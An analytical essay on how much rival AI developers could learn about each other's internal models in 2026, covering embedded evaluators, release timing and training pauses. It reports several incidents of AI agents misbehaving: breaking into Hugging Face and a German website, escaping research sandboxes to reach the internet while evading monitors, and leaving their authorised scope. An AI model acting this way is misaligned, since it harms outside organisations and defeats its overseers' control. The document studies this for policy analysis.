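The gap between the capabilities of developers' internal and public models is hard to observe. METR produced some of the best evidence on it in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. The companies also gave METR non-public information about their pace of progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2026 METR source for the gap, probably this report.

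METR's public report gave rivals much less information than METR had. METR wrote a private report for each company, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, and each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, though the companies had no editorial control over the conclusions. The exercise covered mid-February to mid-March and the public report appeared on 19 May, so its information was at least two months old.

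A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also shows a gap between internal access and release, marking Claude Mythos Preview once when staff gained access and again when Anthropic released it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), companies often use a model internally long before release, yet until recently outside evaluators usually tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and offers embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in concluding that they are necessary.

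A developer may also choose to reveal what an unreleased model can do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had also used for a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced the month before. OpenAI had therefore had the model for at least a few weeks without releasing it, but outsiders couldn't tell when it first had the model or when it would release it.

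The manuscripts are stronger evidence than a press release because mathematicians can check them. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A correct proof shows the least the model can do. But OpenAI decided which results to publish and when, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed or how much computing it used.

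If Birch was deciding whether to release its model before Alder's, an announcement like this might make it hurry. If it was deciding whether to keep spending, the announcement might convince it that it was too far behind to catch up.

### What internal models can do

The evidence from 2026 contradicts the assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that hidden models bring in no profit and cause no danger.

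Internal models are already useful to their developers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, did significant engineering work at AI companies. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, and the figure doesn't separate released models from internal ones. But if an internal model helps to build its successor, a company that secretly speeds up gains a larger lead than in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That makes cheating more tempting, so companies could sustain pacing only at shorter lags.

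Internal models can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. *Racing to Ruin* fits this case better because it treats development itself as dangerous.

The gap could also grow if companies became more cautious about release but not research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A long period without releases would then give rivals even less evidence of whether a company had stopped.

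### Data centres, staff and leaks

Data centres are among the few signals rivals can see before a model is released. They take a long time to build and are hard to hide, and organisations such as Epoch AI estimate their power capacity from satellite images and permits. Rivals can use these estimates to work out roughly how much computing power a developer will have, but not how the developer will use it. The same data centre can train a new model or run existing ones for customers. If Alder stopped training and used the spare computing power to serve customers, its data centres might look just as busy from outside.

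Developers can also rent computing from other companies, and a company may change its spending plans after announcing them. The most useful figure would be the amount of computing used for each training run. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats information about its computing and training as commercially sensitive.

People who change jobs can bring more detailed knowledge, but usually only their new employer benefits. Recruitment can also spread information about a company's practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it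 will help them get the job, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance.

Departing employees may also speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* quotes his claim that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Someone who has worked at both companies can compare their attitudes better than most outsiders can, but a general accusation like this doesn't show how far either company has got.

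Leaks can reveal what a developer would rather hide. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website and that company officials had kept the incident quiet. A developer has less control over a leak than over its system card, but the leaker chooses what to disclose and may have a motive. Leaks also tend to reveal events, and a stop may produce fewer events to leak unless it is large enough for many employees to notice.

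### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

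OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in late October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted information.

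Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more freedom. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

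Only METR has this level of access so far. Anthropic's other evaluators are at an earlier stage. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and rules on publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

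Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month trial in which six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

OpenAI places substantial limits on its outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo can interview. Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

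In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks they may meet OpenAI's weaker commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September. That seems a fair reading. By December 2026, Anthropic had carried out most of its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun a more limited trial with four.

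### What rivals would learn from the evaluators

The evaluators will learn far more than rivals will. Rivals should learn about safety failures, weak safeguards and perhaps broken commitments from the evaluators' published reports. But the companies do not want those reports to reveal how to build a better model. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

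An evaluator that works with several AI companies could carry information between them. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given METR access to their models. Anthropic has rules meant to prevent leaks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR employees work separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic also withholds details of its model architecture because evaluators may work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share them after an internal review if the need is great enough.

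Rivals could still exchange useful information despite this separation. If Alder and Birch had both promised to stay below a certain pace, the same organisation could check both and report only whether each had kept its promise, so neither would learn the other's methods. Fudenberg and Koh suggest a similar role for an outside evaluator, except that they want companies to commit to revealing internal progress to rivals. Amodei's plan requires evaluators to check commitments, but coordinated limits on the pace of development are a separate, later step. In November, he was still proposing such limits as a principle for future legislation.

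Without a shared commitment, an evaluator might have no reason to tell rivals that a developer had stopped or had secretly advanced. Its report could also come too late. The public summary of OpenAI's summer trial described a monitoring system as it had been three months earlier. A company deciding whether to match a rival's stop would need much more frequent updates.

Evaluators may also miss things. METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Confirming that a developer has stopped could be even harder, because it means searching the whole company.

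If a company refuses to admit evaluators, its rivals should treat the refusal as weak evidence that the company is still racing. A company that had stopped might also refuse, because it would still have trade secrets to protect.

### How the models' assumptions compare with the evidence

No model makes all the assumptions in the table below, and some relax one or more of them. The release-timing models need fewer assumptions than the stopping models because a public release is easy to see and hard to fake.

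Companies also disagree about the danger itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three companies, assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI advances at full speed with little attention to safety, and uses 25% as a lower case. It also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these don't measure the same thing as the 75%. In the model, racing rather than coordinating adds 69 percentage points of risk in the baseline and 21 in the lower case.

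| Assumption | What the evidence shows | Which conclusion it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| There are two players | At least four companies were developing frontier models in 2026. | In *Racing to Ruin*, fast news can make it worthwhile to stop first. With more companies, one that refuses to stop is enough to keep the danger going. |
| Payoffs are known | Companies keep details of their computing and training private, so rivals can only estimate their costs. | Gieczewski predicts when each company will quit from costs that both can see. Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs for pacing also require companies to know what the other gains from progress. |
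| Signals are independent | Companies see the same benchmarks and hire each other's staff. | In Moscarini and Squintani's model, a rival's persistence is encouraging because it reflects separate evidence. It is less encouraging if both companies rely on the same evidence. |
| News is truthful | Developers choose what to announce and can influence test set-ups, and evaluators' reports may contain redactions. | Fudenberg and Koh's limit on how long companies overshoot relies on accurate news of a stop. After a false report, a company might stop alone or start ignoring such reports. |
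| Companies share a common prior (the same initial beliefs) | Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. | In *Racing to Ruin*, both companies stop by a predictable ceiling if they can see each other stop. A company that thinks the danger is lower may carry on. |
| Stopping is a clear act | A company can slow down, pause only some of its work, or withhold a model while continuing research. | The same ceiling depends on each company seeing the other stop for good. Moscarini and Squintani's inferences from a rival's exit also become unreliable. |

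## Releases, delays and pauses in 2025 and 2026

Developers in a preemption game hurry when they expect a rival to release, while those in a war of attrition keep spending in the hope that a rival will give up. The dates when AI companies released models and paused work provide a rough check on both predictions, but most fit more than one explanation.

### Releases that fell close together

OpenAI and Anthropic have often released models within days of each other. The table lists some of the closest pairs. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a table of AI models, and from OpenAI's list of releases.

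| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Same day |
| 5 and 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | 2 days |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Minutes |
| 16 and 23 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 7 days |
| 1 and 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 days |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Same day |
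| 9 and 17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 8 days |

The February pair of launches looks most like a race. According to El Español's *La guerra entre ChatGPT y Claude se agrava* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, both companies had scheduled their launches for 10:00 Pacific time, and Anthropic launched 15 minutes early. If so, Anthropic moved just ahead of its rival, as Alder does in the release-timing models. But a developer that launches 15 minutes early can gain little more than the first headlines, and it gives up almost no testing time.

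The second same-day pair of releases in 2026 came ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, described OpenAI as countering Anthropic with two cheaper models. OpenAI must have trained them beforehand, so at most it chose the release date in response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* still recommended Astra, released earlier that month, for the most demanding work. The launch therefore made OpenAI's technology cheaper but did not raise its highest level of capability.

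TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three Gemini 4 releases between 10 and 18 November, so Google was one of three American companies that launched major models within ten days.

### Who held the lead

Epoch AI also combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

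OpenAI often overtook its own models, so the lead passed between companies fewer than 17 times. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI took first place in September 2024. Google took it in March 2025 and again in November 2025, and OpenAI regained it within about three weeks each time. The lead had therefore changed companies four times by June 2026, or six if Anthropic's few minutes in front on 5 February are counted.

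Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex 155.9, but each score's confidence interval is more than ten points wide. Scores can also shift when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and recalculates the index, so the ranking is not exactly what the companies saw at the time.

Three weeks is too short to build a frontier model from scratch, so both times OpenAI quickly returned to first place, it must have had its model nearly finished when Google released its own. The "ghost" model describes this situation, in which a developer doesn't know whether its rival has a finished model in reserve. The dates don't show whether OpenAI released its models sooner because of Google.

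### How many close releases would chance produce?

Suppose two developers each release eight models a year, on days chosen independently and at random. There are 8 × 8 = 64 ways to pair a release from one with a release from the other, and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of falling on the same day. The expected number of same-day pairs is

64 / 365 ≈ 0.18 a year.

A gap of up to three days in either direction allows seven possible days, so the expected number of pairs within three days of each other is 64 × 7/365, or about 1.2 a year. In a typical year, the chance of at least one such pair is 71%, and the chance of at least one same-day pair is 16%.

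The companies' real release rates were slightly higher. From July 2025 to June 2026, Anthropic released the main models in Epoch AI's table on nine separate days, and OpenAI released its own on ten.

| Gap between releases | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.25 | 2 |
| Up to 3 days | 1.7 | 3 |
| Up to 7 days | 3.7 | 4 |

Two or more same-day pairs would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Three or more pairs within three days would occur by chance about 25% of the time, and the number of pairs within a week is almost exactly what would be expected by chance. Releases clustered on the same day, but there is no sign that the companies also tended to release in the same week.

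Much of it disappears once the calculation allows for weekdays. Neither company released any of these models on a Friday or at a weekend. Anthropic released on two Mondays, three Tuesdays, one Wednesday and three Thursdays, and OpenAI on one Monday, three Tuesdays and six Thursdays. If each release keeps its weekday but falls in a random week, the expected number of same-day pairs is

(2 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 6) / 52 ≈ 0.56.

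The chance of two or more same-day pairs is then 11%. The launch on 22 September 2026 adds a third pair. On a rougher count for the 17 months to November 2026, the chance of three or more is about 1% if all days are equally likely and about 5% with the weekday adjustment.

Even 5% overstates the evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic are one of many pairs of developers and attract attention partly for releasing on the same day. If ten companies each released eight models a year independently, about eight same-day pairs a year would occur by chance. Epoch AI's table includes some that nobody would see as a direct contest, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model on 29 September 2025, and a Google and an Alibaba model on 19 May 2026.

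### What else could bring releases together

Both companies may have been responding to the Super Bowl, the most-watched advertising slot in the United States, which took place the same week as their February launches. El Español mentions a quarrel over an Anthropic Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI, and Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) notes that OpenAI advertised its coding app, Codex. Two companies that wanted to launch coding models just before the game would have had only a few days to choose from. Conferences can also lead companies to launch at about the same time, since the dates are known months ahead.

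Shared hardware cycles are a less likely cause. Developers that receive a new generation of chips at the same time may finish training at similar times, but that would put their releases in the same month or quarter, not on the same day. It would also produce more pairs of releases within a week of each other than chance predicts, and the actual number was barely above that.

Advance knowledge of a rival's launch could better explain same-day releases, because a developer with a finished model can easily move its own launch by a day or two. OpenAI publicly named Astra as an upcoming model on 18 August 2026, so Anthropic had at least two weeks' warning before it released Fable 5.1. Outside testers may also learn of a launch early. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates its report on GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on real tasks to 17 November, the day OpenAI released the model, which suggests Epoch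 AI had access beforehand.

Leaks give less reliable warnings. On 2 November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had appeared in a user's billing records and that Anthropic's published code mentioned a "Claude Mythos 5.5". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days later. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the leaked version number was either wrong or belonged to a different model. A rival that believed the leak would have known roughly when to expect competing models, but not how strong they would be.

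### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its own AI agents had escaped their restrictions.

The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

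Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But it resumed the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing Astra six days later.

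OpenAI set no conditions based on its rivals' actions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He apparently expected others to reach similar capabilities whether or not OpenAI paused.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. Agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the agents had not found an easy way to do this without its monitors noticing.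 The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the pause also helped companies that had not paused.

Rivals could not have used either pause to coordinate a joint stop. Axios reports that OpenAI first mentioned pausing some work in early August but gave the details on 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended. The second pause was public by 25 September, with six days left. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. For 22 days after the second pause ended, twice the length of the pause, a rival relying on public announcements could have thought that OpenAI was still stopped. If Anthropic had paused on 25 September and waited for news that OpenAI had resumed, it would have been paused alone for about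 three weeks.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* leaves out this second lag because firms in its model can never restart. When pauses are temporary, a company that matches its rival's pause can end up worse off if it learns late that the rival has restarted. It therefore has a reason to ignore the pause unless the rival also promises to announce when it ends.

OpenAI's releases did not reveal the pause. The company launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after the pause began, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. A company can pause training and still release models it has already trained, or continue training without releasing anything.

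Outsiders had little opportunity to check. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research were at OpenAI for part of the first pause, but they had come to review its monitoring system. When they reported new vulnerabilities in October, OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards. The researchers said they had not verified the fixes.

No rival appears to have paused in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the second pause, probably without knowing about it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Google (September 2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. That was five days after the pause became public, but Google may have set the date much earlier, and a release is weak evidence of whether Google's training had slowed.

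### Delayed and cancelled releases

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A rival would have learned of this from the press on 28 September and could not have tested the model to confirm the reason. A rival that inferred OpenAI had stopped would have been wrong, because OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the next day and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with additional filters for some cybersecurity requests. The gap between the cancelled release and its replacement was therefore between two and a half and seven weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2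 during that time. No public evidence shows that Anthropic timed this release to use the gap, or that it delayed a release because OpenAI had.

Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic published the post on 31 August and released Fable 5.1 the next day. Its rivals could not have matched the pause during those weeks because they did not yet know about it.

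Meta's delay is harder to date. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. Rivals and other outsiders can't easily tell a safety delay from a model that is simply late, because a company that has missed its own deadline has a reason to call the delay a safety measure.

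In all these cases, the companies cited concerns about their own models. None made its pause depend on a rival's, and none stopped permanently.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of the companies' written commitments depend on what rivals do. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

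This rule resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that, when teams can see each other's capability, a leader can be careful without being overtaken only if its lead is large. It also has the same weakness when developers are close together. If Alder and Birch both follow the rule and neither has a significant lead, neither pauses.

The rule also requires Anthropic to know how far ahead it is. In June 2026, Epoch AI's index scored Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that difference equals about a week of progress, but the confidence interval for Fable 5 alone covers about nine months. Anthropic could not have shown a significant lead from public scores, and it knows only its own unreleased models.

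A trailing company might try to look weaker than it is. If Birch knows that Alder will pause only with a large lead, Birch can gain by hiding its progress until Alder stops. Rivals would then learn less from each other's silence, because a company that was catching up would have the same reason to stay quiet as one that was struggling.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so this provision may change.

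This clause is more practical than Anthropic's because a release is much easier to observe than a lead. "Comparable safeguards" are harder to judge, and OpenAI would be judging a competitor. A single careless release could also give every company with such a clause a reason to relax its requirements.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This promise applies to the company that is behind, whereas Anthropic's policy calls for a pause only from the company in front. If both companies applied their rules to the same race, and each could see that Anthropic was far ahead, both might stop competing. Neither rule would make OpenAI slow down if it were far ahead.

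Hassabis and Amodei set a stricter condition at Davos in January 2026, when they said that every competitor would have to pause too. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, Hassabis was describing a simultaneous stop rather than an offer to go first. Such a stop would fail if even one company refused, or if he could not be sure that all had agreed.

The remarks are also weak evidence of what either man would do. A chief executive who never intended to stop could safely say the same thing, because he would expect the condition never to be met. Events in 2026 did not test the remarks, because OpenAI paused alone. Its first pause was only partial, and in the second case it paused for less than two weeks at a time.

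### Preemption, attrition or neither?

Anthropic's 15-minute head start is the clearest observation that fits preemption, if the account of the schedule is right. Close release dates are weaker evidence of preemption than they seem, because preemption spread the two releases far apart in the visible race described earlier, where the second company could still earn half by releasing later. Companies release at nearly the same time when both expect little advantage from being first, or when each would release immediately rather than let the other release alone. These two causes have very different implications for safety.

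Preemption could also be strong without producing clusters. If every developer constantly feared being overtaken, all of them would test for less time and release more often, but their release dates might still look random. The harm would be the shorter testing before each release, which can't be seen from release dates.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the simplest preemption models. OpenAI gave up an October release even though Anthropic had released a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, that decision would make sense if another month of work added more value than OpenAI was likely to lose by waiting. In Choi and colleagues' model, it would make sense if tests had made Astra seem more likely to be unsafe and OpenAI expected to pay for enough of any resulting harm.

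None of these companies has left the race, so nothing in the record looks clearly like the end of a war of attrition. Their spending at least fits a contest that continues. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But in a war of attrition, each company keeps paying to compete while wishing its rival had already left so that it could stop. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn revenue from their models, so they would have reasons to spend heavily even if each was certain that the other would never quit.

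The pauses fit neither game well. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company gains no safety by stopping while an equally advanced rival continues. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some work without waiting for anyone else, most likely because much of the danger they saw came from their own systems. An agent that breaks out of OpenAI's research cluster harms OpenAI, and a pause can reduce that harm whatever Anthropic does. Stopping alone is then much less of a sacrifice, as in the earlier variation where each active company contributes half of the hazard. This gives some hope for small, targeted pauses, but it doesn't show that a company would stop for long to reduce a danger that its rivals would keep creating.

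Collecting more dates of the same kind would settle these questions only slowly. Suppose rivalry doubled the number of OpenAI and Anthropic releases within three days of each other, from the 1.7 a year expected by chance to 3.4. An 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% significance level would require more than five years of data. Even then, a shared calendar, rather than rivalry, could explain the result.

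Internal plans would be much more informative. If they showed that a company moved its launch to an earlier date the day after a rival's announcement, that would be direct evidence of preemption. The same records could show whether the company cancelled any safety tests to meet the new date. For pauses, the useful records would show when each company learned that a rival had stopped and whether it then considered stopping too. Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems could collect both kinds of records if their agreements allowed it.
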